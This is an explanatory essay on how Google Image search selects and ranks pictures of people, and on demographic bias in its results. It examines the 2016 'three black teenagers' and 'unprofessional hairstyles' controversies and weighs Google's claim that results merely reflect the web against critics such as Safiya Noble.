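# Bias in image search results for people and occupations, and whether search engines reflect or shape society

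## How an image search engine chooses pictures of people

An image search engine takes a typed query and returns a ranked grid of pictures from the web. This account follows Google's engine, Google Images, which launched in July 2001. In *Celebrating 25 years of visual search innovation*, Kellett (2026) recalls that people had been searching the year before for a green Versace dress Jennifer Lopez had worn, and a page of text links could not show it to them.

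Image searches often name a kind of person, such as a nurse, a chief executive or a teenager. The results show a particular mix of women and men, ages, skin colours, clothes and poses. Researchers have been counting who appears in these results since at least 2013, usually in the first 100 pictures, and the mix often differs from that of the people who hold the jobs. The debate is over whether search engines only reflect existing imbalances on the web and in society, or also shape what people believe. Google took the first position in 2016, after searches for Black and for white teenagers returned very different pictures. Judging either position requires knowing how a photograph gets from a camera to the top of the results, and who makes decisions along the way.

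### From the web to the index

Much of the work of answering an image query such as "nurse" happens before anyone types it. In its guide for website owners, updated in August 2025, Google divides the work of search into crawling, indexing and serving. A program called Googlebot crawls the web by following links from known pages to new ones and downloading text, images and videos. It skips pages whose owners forbid crawling, and it may not reach pages behind a login. Google then analyses the material and stores it in a very large database, the index. Where several pages have similar content, Google groups them and picks the most representative one to show. Google does not guarantee that it will index any page, and it lists low-quality content among the common obstacles to indexing.

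Google advises publishers to use standard HTML image elements, because it does not index images that a page loads through its style sheet (the code that controls layout). It also invites them to submit an image sitemap, a list of pictures that the crawler might otherwise miss. These technical details probably favour a stock agency with web staff over a small hospital whose photographs of its own nurses are stored on an internal network.

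Before a search engine indexes a picture of a nurse, a photographer has chosen whom to photograph and how to pose them, an agency has chosen which pictures to sell, and a publisher has chosen one to put beside an article. Google (2012) named bloggers, media outlets and stock photo sites as suppliers of its image results, and none of them sets out to provide a representative sample of nurses. In 2014 the stock photo agency Getty Images and the Lean In Foundation began an effort to change how stock photographs show working women. According to Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), they argued that existing pictures supported stereotypes of these women as sidelined, sexualised or in supporting roles. If the available pictures are skewed in this way, an index that copied them faithfully would be skewed too.

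### Matching the query to words

The older way for a search engine to find out what a photograph shows is to read the text around it. Google uses the content of the page, including captions and image titles. It says the most important attribute for telling it more about an image is the alt text, a written description that publishers attach to a picture for people who cannot see it. The file name, according to Google, gives only "very light clues".

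Caption writers have a good deal of influence over which pictures a search returns. Suppose photographers took equal numbers of pictures of men and women in scrubs, but caption writers tended to write "nurse" under the women and "hospital staff" or "doctor" under the men. The results for "nurse" would show mostly women, even though neither the photographers nor the search company had favoured them.

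The searcher's choice of words also affects which pictures appear. Google corrects spelling and adds synonyms, so a page can match without containing the exact query, and the language of the query determines the language of most results. The English word "nurse" doesn't specify gender, but a French searcher has to pick *infirmier* (masculine) or *infirmière* (feminine), which may determine much of the gender balance before any ranking begins.

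Text matching can also link a picture to a phrase without regard to the writer's point. In 2016 an MBA student noticed that a search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned mainly Black women with natural hair, while a search for "professional" styles returned white women. *Do Google's 'unprofessional hair' results show it is racist?*, a Guardian article that ran in the South China Morning Post, traced many of the pictures to blogs, articles and Pinterest boards. Many of these were by people of colour protesting against the judgement that such hair is unprofessional, so the words "unprofessional" and "hair" appeared near the photographs. One picture came from a post criticising a university's ban on dreadlocks and cornrows.

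### Matching the query to the picture itself

Computer vision, software that derives information from an image's pixels, has become a larger part of the process. In 2012 Google wrote only that it "may" use it. Edwards (2018), in *Making visual content more useful in Search*, described a system that modelled hundreds of millions of fine-grained concepts. It could label a photograph of a tiger "feline" or "big cat" without using words on the page. Google's current documentation for publishers lists computer vision alongside alt text and page content, but doesn't specify which model it uses or how much weight each signal gets.

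Published research does explain one way of doing this. A joint image-text model places words and pictures in a single numerical space, so that a program can measure the distance between them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, set out the method and tested it. One part of the model, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector. A text encoder turns the query into a vector of the same length. In CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on an enormous number of image-text pairs from the internet, each vector has about 500 entries. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector *v* and the query's vector *c*:

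S(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. For example, with two numbers per item, let "nurse" be (3, 4), one photograph (4, 3) and another (0, 5). The photographs score 24/25 = 0.96 and 20/25 = 0.80, so the first ranks higher. A real system does the same with many more numbers per item and returns the highest-scoring pictures.

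Training determines where the encoders position pictures and words. The company's engineers choose the training material, which includes captions written by thousands of people outside the company. In the contrastive method that Wang and colleagues describe, the training program adjusts the encoders until a picture scores higher with its own caption, by some margin, than with a different picture's caption. If most training pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, visual features common in pictures of women help the model find the right match, and the model can come to associate the word with those features. A photograph of a male nurse may then score lower for "nurse", however well its publisher has described it.

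Wang and colleagues tested for gender bias in image search using two standard photo collections, MS-COCO and Flickr30K. They removed gendered words from the captions, so that "a little girl" became "a little child", and used the neutral captions as queries. For "a person is cooking", only two of CLIP's top ten pictures showed women. In some tests, nearly 70 per cent of the retrieved pictures showed men. For each query, they measured bias by subtracting the number of pictures of women from the number of pictures of men and dividing by the sum of the two. Eight men and two women would give 0.6, and an even split would give zero.

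Because that measure uses an even split as its standard, it cannot separate bias in the model from an imbalance in the collection it searches. If Flickr30K holds more photographs of men cooking than of women cooking, an unbiased program would also return more of men. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP and an older model called SCAN, not Google's system. They showed that a query without any gendered word can still produce results heavily skewed toward one gender.

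### Ranking and filtering

Far more pictures match "nurse" than anyone will scroll through, so their order matters a great deal. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, which covers Search as a whole, lists the meaning of the query, the relevance, quality and usability of the content, and the searcher's context, such as location, past searches and settings. Links from other prominent websites are one sign of a page's quality. For image search, Edwards reported in 2018 that Google had given more weight to the authority of the page hosting the picture, to recently updated pages, and to pages where the picture is central and near the top.

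All of this favours good pages, which may not show a typical nurse. A recruitment site with many incoming links can have its one photograph of a smiling model ranked above hundreds of ordinary ward photographs. The publisher and everyone who linked to the site make that choice, under rules that the search company wrote. Google also says its systems are not designed to infer searchers' sensitive characteristics, such as race or religion, but that assurance does not cover the mix of people in the pictures.

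Searchers then influence what later searchers see. Google says that it uses aggregated and anonymised interaction data to assess relevance. The court's September 2025 opinion in the US antitrust case against Google, quoted in *New Court Docs* by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, describes records of which link a user clicks, how long the user hovers over it and how quickly the user comes back. Google trains Navboost, a ranking component that draws on past clicks, on 13 months of such data from users worldwide. When the site asked about these signals, Google's Danny Sullivan confirmed their use but declined to explain how they work.

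The skew could arise without anyone intending it. If people click slightly more often on pictures of nurses who look the way they expect, those clicks could move similar pictures higher in the results for the next person. People outside Google don't know how strongly this happens in Google Images, because the court passages and Google's own account both describe Search in general.

Google also uses explicit human judgement. More than 10,000 "search quality raters" around the world study its guidelines, pass a test and then assess results on behalf of ordinary users. Their feedback helps the company refine its measures of quality. Google concedes that relevance and trustworthiness are ultimately human judgements, so it is hard to treat the order of image results as a plain fact about the web.

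The last step is filtering. Google's SafeSearch setting shows, blurs or blocks explicit images. The searcher picks the setting, publishers can label their pages to help it work, and Google decides what counts as explicit. A photograph of a nurse party costume can be suggestive without being explicit, so it may stay in the results for "nurse" beside pictures of people who work on wards.

### The results page in 2026

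Image results still appear in a grid of linked thumbnails, but that is no longer the only place people see them. In September 2025 Google added pictures to AI Mode, its conversational form of search, so a user can describe what they want, look at a set of linked pictures and ask for changes. Stein and Rincon (2025), in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*, call the technique "visual search fan-out", in which the software analyses the main subject and secondary objects in an image and runs several queries in the background. The user sees the combined results but not the queries.

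In July 2026, Kellett announced a new home page for Google Images, at first for desktop users in the United States, with a gallery tailored to each signed-in user's interests. That month Google also began adding image generation to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. A generated picture of a nurse comes from the searcher's prompt and a model that Google trained, rather than from a photographer or publisher. These changes make bias harder to measure, because a count of the first 100 pictures in the ordinary grid covers only that grid, and a growing share of the pictures people see may appear elsewhere.

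### What counts as a skew

Judging whether the results for "nurse" are skewed requires a benchmark, meaning a distribution to compare them with. If labour statistics put women at 88 per cent of nurses, then 88 women among 100 single-person pictures would match that benchmark. Kay and colleagues used figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, though later researchers have disputed which benchmark is right.

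Under-representation means that a group's share of the image results, averaged over many queries, is lower than its share in the benchmark. For example, women might hold half the jobs but appear in 45 per cent of the pictures. Stereotype exaggeration means that the results exaggerate the majority gender's share of an occupation. A job that is 75 per cent male might have results that are 85 per cent male, and the same applies to jobs dominated by women. The two can occur together. In male-dominated jobs, both increase the share of men in the results. In a job like nursing, under-representation lowers the share of women while exaggeration raises it, so the count may look accurate even when both are present.

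Portrayal bias is bias in how people are shown, regardless of how many appear. Kay and colleagues called one example the "sexy construction worker problem", after pictures of women in hard hats who were plainly models in sexualised costumes. Search results can include the right share of women and still portray them this way.

### Three sources of bias

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a computer system as biased when it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions must be met, so a lopsided grid of images is not enough; somebody must also argue that the lopsidedness is unfair. They then distinguished three sources of bias.

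Pre-existing bias comes from individuals or society. In the nurse example, it enters through the photographer's casting, the caption writer's habits and the expectations that influence which images users click. Kay and colleagues point out that even an engine with impartial algorithms and unprejudiced designers will pass on the bias of its material if it indexes that material representatively.

Technical bias arises from constraints in the system's design. The search for "unprofessional" hair is a fair example, because a method that relies on nearby words could not distinguish a protest from an endorsement. Joint image-text models are harder to classify because their captions reflect society's habits, which is pre-existing bias, but engineers choose the training pairs and scoring method.

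Emergent bias appears when a system is in use and does not fit its users' abilities or values. Edwards described the 2018 changes to Google Images as helping people shop, style a room or finish a DIY project. Ranking a product page first makes sense for someone buying shoes, but a teacher looking for a picture of a nurse for a careers lesson, or a pupil wondering who becomes a nurse, uses the same ranking for a different purpose.

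The categories are easier to tell apart in theory than in a page of results. Kay and colleagues counted men and women in Google's image results from July 2013, but left open whether the differences they found came from the prevalence of such images on web pages or from Google's ranking. Separating the two would require comparing the results with the pool of images they were drawn from, and only the search company can see that whole pool.

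## The 2016 searches for Black and white teenagers

In early June 2016 Kabir Alli, an 18-year-old about to graduate from Clover Hill High School in Midlothian, Virginia, filmed himself using Google Images. He typed "three black teenagers" and scrolled through rows of mugshots. Then he changed "black" to "white" and got smiling groups of teenagers, mostly in stock photographs. He posted the clip on Twitter. Splinter's *'Black teenagers' vs. 'white teenagers'* dates the post to Monday 6 June and the BBC's *'Three black teenagers' Google search sparks Twitter row* to 7 June, possibly because of the time difference. The BBC reported more than 60,000 retweets, and Splinter reported 67,687 later that week.

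Others had noticed the contrast before Alli. A British YouTuber who calls himself Antoine Speaks made a video about the same two searches in March. *#threeblackteenagers Reveals Online Search Habits*, a student news item by Calhoun from the University of Georgia, shows the same contrast in screenshots with file names dated 4 April. Alli had heard about it from a friend. He told USA Today, in a story that the television station KREM also ran, that he hadn't expected it to be true.

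Two accounts differ on how many of the pictures for "three black teenagers" were mugshots, and neither gives a count. Mic's *Google "Three Black Teenagers" vs. "Three White Teenagers"* (2016) described almost nothing but mugshots. Speaks's Guardian article from that week, *The 'three black teenagers' search shows it is society, not Google* (2016), said the query brought up some ordinary happy pictures as well as "far too many" mugshots.

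### Google's statement and Alli's own view

Google sent much the same statement to several news organisations, including the BBC, which printed it. Google called its image results "a reflection of content from across the web", including how often types of image appear and how people describe them online. It said this means that "unpleasant portrayals of sensitive subject matter" can affect the results for a query. It added that the results "don't reflect Google's own opinions or beliefs" and that it values a diversity of perspectives, ideas and cultures. In the Daily Mail's *Google Image search for 'three black teenagers' vs 'three white teenagers'* (2016), a spokesperson more bluntly called the matter "fundamentally a societal problem" and pointed to the descriptions that media articles attach to their pictures.

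Alli told USA Today that he did not think Google was racist and that he understood the results came from an algorithm. He also said that Black males "making poor choices" played a major role. But he thought Google should have more control over such results, and that it shouldn't be so hard to find normal pictures of three Black teenagers. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was writing a book on racism in search engines, asked who was responsible for Google's algorithm if Google was not.

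### Where the pictures probably came from

Google did not publish a list of the pages behind the two sets of results, so any explanation of them is partly reconstructed. Speaks gave the fullest explanation at the time, tracing most of the pictures to stock photography and news sites.

Stock photographers label their pictures of models so that advertisers can find and buy them. A company that wants white teenagers for a brochure will search for those words, which gives the photographer a reason to mention race. Speaks argued that such pictures had more buyers because white people make up a larger share of the population in Britain and the United States. He also blamed companies for assuming that white customers would avoid products advertised by Black models.

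However, the stock photo site Shutterstock returned cheerful pictures of Black teenagers for the same phrase, according to a press report collected in the AI Incident Database's entry *Biased Google Image Results*. A shortage of such pictures therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps fewer publishers had bought them and put them on prominent pages, as Speaks's argument about demand would suggest.

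News sites had a different reason to mention race. When a newspaper reports an arrest, the photograph's caption and alt text may well give the suspects' race and age. The wording of the query probably made the problem worse, because police descriptions contain a number, a race and an age group, whereas few people would label a snapshot of their friends "three black teenagers". Text matching therefore favours pages where someone had a reason to write such a phrase, often to sell pictures of white teenagers or to report crimes involving Black teenagers.

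A mugshot records an arrest, which may not lead to a conviction. According to Mic, Speaks pointed out that courts had acquitted many of the people in these pictures, but the press kept using their mugshots. The police also influence which mugshots are online. In the week of Alli's video, Americans were arguing about Brock Turner, a white former Stanford student who had been convicted of sexual assault in March. Mic reported that the sheriff's office did not release his mugshot until that Monday. Until then, newspapers had been using a smiling school portrait.

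### Race and mugshots in American crime news

This explanation depends on American crime coverage showing Black suspects unusually often, or in unusually damaging ways. Researchers had been testing that for decades, mostly on television news. Dixon and Linz (2000), in *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers*, drew a random sample of local news from seven Los Angeles stations, beginning in October 1995, with two half-hour afternoon or evening slots per station each week. Black people were over-represented among the lawbreakers on screen, and white and Latino people were under-represented, compared with California Department of Justice arrest figures for the two counties the stations served.

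Media Matters (2015), a progressive group that monitors the press, made a similar comparison using coverage by four New York stations from August to December 2014. It compared the racial makeup of the suspects whose race it could identify with four-year averages of police arrest figures. The count is weaker evidence than a random sample because an advocacy group made it and it covers only a few months, but it is much closer in time to Alli's search.

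Police forces also publish crime stories. Grunwald, Nyarko and Rappaport (2022), in *Police agencies on Facebook overreport on Black suspects*, collected posts from almost 14,000 Facebook pages of American law enforcement agencies. According to Stanford Law School's *Police Facebook Posts Disproportionately Highlight Crimes Involving Black Suspects*, they used algorithms to find posts that describe both a crime and a suspect's race. They matched nearly 70,000 posts about serious offences to each agency's arrest records.

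| Count | Coverage | Black share of suspects in the coverage | Black share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Linz | Los Angeles television, from 1995 | 37% | 21% |
| Media Matters | New York television, 2014: murder | 74% | 54% |
| Media Matters | New York television, 2014: theft | 84% | 55% |
| Media Matters | New York television, 2014: assault | 73% | 49% |
| Grunwald and colleagues | Police Facebook posts, 2010–2019 | 32% | 20% |

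The Los Angeles percentages come from the University of Michigan's *TV news and minority lawbreakers*, a summary of Dixon and Linz's work, and the Facebook percentages come from Stanford Law School's *How Social Media Shapes Our Perceptions About Crime*. Grunwald and colleagues' main figure, 25 percentage points, is larger because it measures what Facebook users are exposed to relative to local arrests, rather than a simple share of posts. All these counts use arrests as the benchmark, and arrests depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes.

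The Journalist's Resource's *Racial bias and news media reporting* describes a follow-up study by Dixon of Los Angeles news from 2008 to 2012, in which Black people appeared as suspects about as often as expected from the crime figures. A companion study of national news found them under-represented as perpetrators. The over-representation that Dixon and Linz had measured may therefore have faded from some television news by 2016. But web pages can stay online for years, so an image index may hold crime coverage from a decade or more.

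Image results may depend more on how the news shows suspects than on how often it shows them. Dixon and Linz describe a study of 55 days of Chicago television news by the political scientist Robert Entman, who found that 38 per cent of accused Black people were shown physically held by an officer, compared with 18 per cent of accused white people. Reporters named 49 per cent of the accused Black people and 65 per cent of the accused white people.

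The most direct figures on mugshots come from *Innocent Until Proven Guilty* (2021), a report by the consultancy Global Strategy Group, produced with the Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), a legal charity. The report covers five criminal cases with white defendants and five with Black defendants, using 20 to 30 randomly selected online articles about each, 257 in all. According to EJI's *Report Documents Racial Bias in Coverage of Crime by Media* (2021), mugshots appeared in 45 per cent of "cases" with Black defendants and 8 per cent of those with white defendants. Because 45 per cent of five cases is not a whole number, the figures presumably refer to articles or pictures.

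The gap is large, but the consultancy chose the ten cases, and they are not closely matched. At least two of the white defendants were police officers, and newspapers could probably get official portraits of them. Even with hundreds of articles about them, ten hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate a national rate.

The same report found that coverage was 50 per cent more likely to name white defendants. This could affect search, though neither Entman nor the consultancy was studying that effect. Text matching ties a photograph to the suspect's name if the headline gives it, but if the headline describes the suspect only by age and race, the photograph could appear in results for a query like Alli's.

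Ordinary news pictures do little to offset the mugshots. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias in New York Times* (2024) applied image classifiers to a decade of online articles from the New York Times and Fox News. Both outlets under-represented racial minorities in their pictures and showed them less prominently when they did appear.

Newsrooms have since become more cautious about mugshots. In the Marshall Project's *Newsrooms Rethink a Crime Reporting Staple* (2020), a reporter who had once assembled crime slide shows for a national tabloid described the shift away from them. Webb's undergraduate thesis, *Blackness and Criminality in N.C.'s Media System* (2024), compared crime pictures from North Carolina in 2019 and 2021 and found far fewer mugshots from both news outlets and police Twitter accounts in the later year. In 2021 the news outlets showed more white suspects than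 Black ones, while the police accounts still showed more Black suspects. At least some publishers have therefore probably put out fewer new mugshots since Alli's search.

### How the results changed

About a day after the post, the Daily Mail reported that the order of the pictures had changed for both queries, more noticeably for the white one. Later that week, Splinter's reporter still got mostly the same pictures as Alli, but mixed with side-by-side comparisons from news articles. In *Three Black Teenagers*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, Shepherd (2016) reported seeing such comparisons a day after the phrase trended on Twitter.

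News coverage explains this well. Articles about the video repeated both search phrases and often included a screenshot of both sets of pictures, so text matching could return that screenshot for either query. Within days, Scroll.in reported that, as a side effect, mugshots of Black teenagers now appeared in the results for "three white teenagers". The evidence is good, because several people saw the change independently and the new pictures were recognisably screenshots of the old results. A Washington Post story that NDTV republished also reported montages linked to news stories about the controversy.

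Noble also described a change that Google made itself. In an extract from her book *Algorithms of Oppression*, published in Time in 2018, she wrote that one of Alli's Twitter followers had posted the results of a Google "tweak". A search for "three white teens" included a "newly introduced" criminal image of a white teenager, and there were more wholesome images of Black teenagers.

The evidence for this is much weaker. Screenshots of different results don't establish whether an engineer intervened or the ranking shifted by itself. The query also used "teens", while Alli had typed "teenagers". It is also unclear whether the pictures were new. HuffPost UK's *Three Black Teenagers* reported that the results for white teenagers in the March video, more than two months before Alli's, already included a teenager in handcuffs in a courtroom. Speaks had also seen happy pictures among the results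 for Black teenagers.

Noble's suspicion was still reasonable. She had searched for "black girls" regularly for years and had seen Google's results move away from pornography in 2012, about five months after she published an article on the subject. Google could have adjusted the teenager results too, but the follower's post does not establish that it did.

### What one pair of queries can establish

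Alli's video shows that an ordinary query with no word for crime could return mostly mugshots. The result was not specific to his account or computer. Splinter's reporter and colleagues got the same results as one another, and HuffPost UK repeated the contrast in Britain and reported similar results on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This is portrayal bias rather than under-representation, because each query specified a race and the results differed in how the teenagers appeared.

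This pair of searches does not show how common such differences are. People shared it because the contrast was shocking, and searches that return similar pictures rarely go viral. Splinter's reporter tried a few variations and found a different problem with "three asian teenagers", which returned mostly girls, often scantily clad. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to choose many queries in advance, vary the wording and the number of people, repeat the searches in different places and code the pictures by fixed rules. Christian Sandvig, an information scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed something similar in the USA Today story. He wanted outsiders to monitor search engines systematically, as *Consumer Reports* does with products.

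The video doesn't show what caused the imbalance either. A page of results with 80 per cent mugshots would match the web if 80 per cent of the online pictures for "three black teenagers" were mugshots, but if only 30 per cent were, Google's ranking would have made the imbalance far worse. Alli would have seen the same results in both cases. His test can no longer be repeated under the original conditions, because the publicity changed what the queries return. When a student reporter searched for "three white teenagers" a few years later for the Reed College Quest article *Algorithms of Oppression*, the top results were screenshots comparing the old results for Black and white teenagers.

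## Google's defence that its results reflect the web

Google's statement about the teenagers was only a few sentences long, but it contains most of an argument. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Image results track what is on the web and how people describe it.
2. Google did not make that content.
3. So the results do not express Google's views.
4. So Google is not to blame for them.

Google stated the first and third steps openly. Nobody disputed the second, and the spokesperson who called the matter a societal problem came close to stating the fourth. The conclusion depends on the first step, the claim that Google's results reflect the web.

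Google had made the same claim twelve years earlier. In spring 2004, the top Google result for "Jew", among some 1.72 million pages, was Jew Watch, an antisemitic hate site. David Krane, Google's director of corporate communications, told the Jewish newspaper J. Weekly that Google "merely reflects what is on the Web". Another Google representative, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004), said the results "essentially reflect the popular opinion of the Web". But *The Google Dilemma*, by the law professor Grimmelmann (2008), quotes a page where Google explained the same result and denied that "the opinions of the general public" had any effect on it.

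These statements are consistent only if "the Web" and "the general public" are different groups of people, as they were in 2004. Google's PageRank formula counted each link to a page as a vote, so only people who published links could vote, and votes from important pages carried more weight. A Jewish activist asked people to link the word "Jew" to a Wikipedia article instead of Jew Watch. Some neo-Nazi sites tried to restore Jew Watch's ranking, but the Wikipedia campaign succeeded, changing the results even though public opinion about Jews presumably had not changed.

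### Five things that results could reflect

Image results could reflect at least five things: the pictures available online, the captions people give them, the clicks of earlier searchers, the make-up of the population, and public opinion. Google's 2016 statement mentioned only the first two. People who defend the results as reflecting society often mean the last two.

The idea that the results reflect the population is the easiest to rule out. The Guardian's article about the hairstyle results also described searches for "man" and "woman", which returned almost entirely white men and a large majority of young white women, although most people in the world are not white. In a Guardian piece defending Google, Speaks noted that Black people make up 13 per cent of Americans and 3 per cent of Britons. Those shares could explain why there were fewer stock pictures of Black teenagers, but not why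 so many of the pictures that did appear were mugshots.

The effect of captions is harder to separate from that of the stock of available pictures, but a later case does so. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains Why Some Image Search Results Look Racist* (2019) describes a search for "black couples" that returned Black couples, while "white couples" returned interracial ones. The web almost certainly has plenty of pictures of white couples. Danny Sullivan, by then at Google, explained that people who post such pictures usually write just "couples", and mention "white" only when the partners are of different races. Search Engine Journal gave a similar explanation for odd results for "white doctors", and found that "Caucasian doctors" worked as expected. In both cases the results matched the wording publishers used but misrepresented the pictures available. They also show that English-speaking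 publishers tend not to mention whiteness unless they are contrasting it with something else.

Users' clicks may also affect the results. The USA Today story that KREM ran said that Google's algorithm learns searchers' biases and reinforces them by showing the same results more often. As evidence, it compared two ordinary web searches on Google. The top results for "white grandma" were a recipe for white bread and a bakery in White Bear Lake, Minnesota, while those for "black grandma" were pornographic videos. On Bing and Yahoo, "black grandma" returned a public television documentary and a pair of "black granny boots". The three companies had much the same public web to draw on, so the pornography at the top of Google's list depended at least partly on Google's ranking or its users. However, this is only one query, and Bing's results for the teenagers had looked much like Google's.

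When people call search a mirror, most seem to mean that it reflects public opinion. In October 2013 the United Nations launched an advertising campaign that used Google's autosuggestions, the phrases Google offers to complete what someone is typing. The suggestions for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves". The advertising agency presented them as a measure of how far the world still was from gender equality. In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble agrees that the phrases are disturbing but objects that the campaign blamed users and ignored the search engine. A search also doesn't necessarily show what the person typing it believes. A pupil writing about the suffrage movement, for example, may well type "women should not vote".

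### The hairstyle results of April 2016

The search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" is the hardest case in which to say simply whether the results reflected society. Bonnie Kamona, the MBA student who noticed the results, posted screenshots on 5 April 2016, and people retweeted them more than 10,000 times in under two days, according to the NZ Herald. Boing Boing (2016) followed the links behind the "professional" and "unprofessional" pictures. The top "professional" ones led to Pinterest boards and "inane listicles", while most of the "unprofessional" ones led to serious discussion, often by people protesting against the prejudice.

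Google had matched the words correctly but reversed the writers' opinion. They had argued against the prejudice, but the grid of thumbnails left out their argument and kept the word "unprofessional" beside the face. The Guardian's writer concluded that the algorithm was mirroring conversations about bias and not "making a ruling". That seems right about the software, but searchers saw a page of Black women's hair returned for "unprofessional" with no sign that the images came from those conversations, which looks very much like a ruling.

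Prejudice is still part of the explanation, because people wrote the protests in response to employers and institutions that treated natural hair as unprofessional. The Daily Dot's *What’s with these racist Google Image searches for ‘professional hair’?* gives the example of the US military, whose 2014 grooming guidelines did not authorise twists and braids until a backlash led to a revision. The results therefore reflected a real prejudice, but through the writing of people who objected to it. If they had not written about it, Google might have had far fewer pictures of Black women to return for the query.

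Google gave a detailed explanation four years later, when similar screenshots spread in June 2020. Cathy Edwards, vice president for Google Images, said its systems "rely on a number of factors, including word matching", and that the words "unprofessional hairstyles" appeared in many of the articles, many of which were "rightly denouncing" discrimination. She also acknowledged that the association could be painful to see without its context. LaCapria (2020) quotes her statement in *‘Unprofessional Hairstyles for Men or Women’*. Google showed captions under the pictures to supply some of the context.

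Edwards's explanation is plausible and matches what people found when they opened the links, but it accounts for only the "unprofessional" results. As The Daily Dot had already pointed out in 2016, protest pages do not explain why Black women and natural hairstyles were missing from the "professional" results. Those results included a white woman with a braided style but no Black women with similar styles. When LaCapria repeated the "professional" searches on 19 June 2020, the results for both men and women still showed mostly white people.

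An article arguing that natural hair is professional would normally contain the word "professional" too, so word matching alone should have put some of the same pictures into both sets of results. Competition between pages probably explains why the two sets differed. Many publishers produce guides to professional hairstyles, illustrated with whichever models they prefer, and these would outrank a protest article. Very few people publish guides to unprofessional hairstyles. If this explanation is right, the "professional" results reflected the publishers' choice of models, while protest articles ranked near the top for "unprofessional" because there was little else to show.

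One of the women in the "unprofessional" results was Jereshia Hawk. She told Tahmincioglu, who interviewed her for the diversity website Fair360, that the picture was four years old, from when she was an intern at Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility. By 2016 she was a pipeline engineer there, and she did not know how her photograph came to rank for the phrase. Even if the results reflected the web, they gave a false impression of at least one person in them.

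The first step of Google's defence is therefore true in the narrow sense that image results track the words near pictures, among other signals. But those words can misrepresent the available pictures, as they did with the white couples, and results based on the words can convey the opposite of what the people who wrote them thought.

### Noble's argument about ranking

The second step, that Google did not make the pictures, was true in 2016, but generated images have since made it less true. Noble accepts this step but thinks it misses the point, because Google decides which of other people's pictures and pages appear first.

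Her argument began in 2009, when a colleague, André Brock, suggested she search Google for "black girls" and see what came up. In 2011 she tried it again while looking for activities to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page of pornography with the children a few feet away. She had assumed her history of reading Black feminist texts would change the results, but it had not. In the extract from her book in Time, she counts the sexual words in the text of the first page of results, although the query contained none. She asks who decided that this was the best information and whom it was best for.

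Part of Noble's answer is that money influences the results. Until 2014 Google did not block explicit content from its advertising programme, so for years the paid results for "black girls" were sexual as well. Money affects the unpaid results less directly. Noble told the Illinois News Bureau that search engines retrieve popular sites, but also sites whose owners have spent money and technical skill on reaching the first page. Youth clubs usually can't afford to compete with pornography companies for those places.

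She also asks how a minority can ever control the way a search engine represents it if popularity determines the order. Suppose 100 people search for "black girls", and 60 of them want pornography while 40 want something else. If there are ten sites of each kind and the clicks spread evenly within each group, each pornographic site gets six clicks and each of the others gets four. An engine that ranked by clicks alone would fill a first page of ten results with pornographic sites, though a page that reflected what the searchers wanted would have six pornographic sites and four others. Google uses many more signals than clicks, but any popularity-based ranking can give the whole first page to what a modest majority of searchers want.

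Noble's method has limits, some of which she states herself. Her chapter covers commercial search from 2009 to 2015, and she expected it to be a historical study by the time people read it. She also notes that audiences who try her searches on their phones see bad results on some days and much better ones on others. She chose queries that she expected to be revealing and interpreted the results herself, so her examples cannot show how common such results were. Some of her comparisons are loose. For example, her screenshot of image results for "ugly" dates from January 2013 and the one for "beautiful" from December 2014, so any difference between them could be due to changes in search results over those 23 months as well as to the words. Like everyone outside Google, she could not observe how much clicks, links or optimisation contributed to a given ranking.

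She fairly answers the last objection by pointing out that people can criticise a racist song on the radio without knowing how radio transmission works. Her strongest evidence is simple enough that the other problems don't undermine it. She and her students kept getting pornography for an innocent query over several years, which shows that the result was not a passing accident. The claim that commercial motives caused it needs more evidence than screenshots can provide.

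### Corrections and selective responsibility

Noble also describes a pattern in which Google first denies responsibility or intent and then turns out to be able to "tweak" or "fix" the result. Her evidence for the teenagers was thin, but a case six months later is better documented. In December 2016 the top results for questions about the Holocaust led to neo-Nazi sites, and searches about ethnic groups led to racist material. Fortune (2016) reported that Google was reluctant to act because it wanted to preserve the integrity of its algorithms. The following week a spokesperson announced changes, and said that judging which pages best answer a query is hard and that "we don't always get it right".

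The second answer is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Google's results reflect the web. If Google only reflected the web, its results would need only to be accurate, and those pages really were on the web. Once the spokesperson spoke of judging pages, Google could no longer present their order as something it had no part in.

Sandvig said in the USA Today story that internet companies are happy to take responsibility for blocking content that makes their sites unpleasant to use and might cost them advertising revenue. When the problem is subtler or doesn't threaten the product, they say that objective algorithms made the decision based on users' own behaviour. He responded to that claim by asking whether programmers were not human too.

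Google has repeatedly acted against content that others created. In 2004, according to the online law casebook H2O, the company said of Jew Watch that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes". Yet Grimmelmann found that Google's German site omitted Jew Watch and carried a notice that the company had removed results for legal reasons. Google also demotes "link farms", groups of sites that link to one another to inflate their ranking. In 2015 it apologised after Google Maps searches for a racial slur led to the White House, and suspended public editing of the maps.

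Google could reply that link farms are cheating, that it must obey German law, and that almost everybody agrees about the slur, whereas deciding how image results should depict teenagers involves a contested judgement. This difference is real and may justify more caution, but it does not show that Google is unable to act or that it plays no part in producing the results.

Responsibility for biased results can also be hard to assign when more than one company is involved. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, found that Google searches for names associated with Black people often produced advertisements suggesting an arrest record. This happened for 81 to 86 per cent of such names on one of the two websites she tested, and for 92 to 95 per cent on the other. In replies that may both have been true, Google said that advertisers choose their own keywords, and one of the advertisers said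 that it had no technology for connecting a name with a race.

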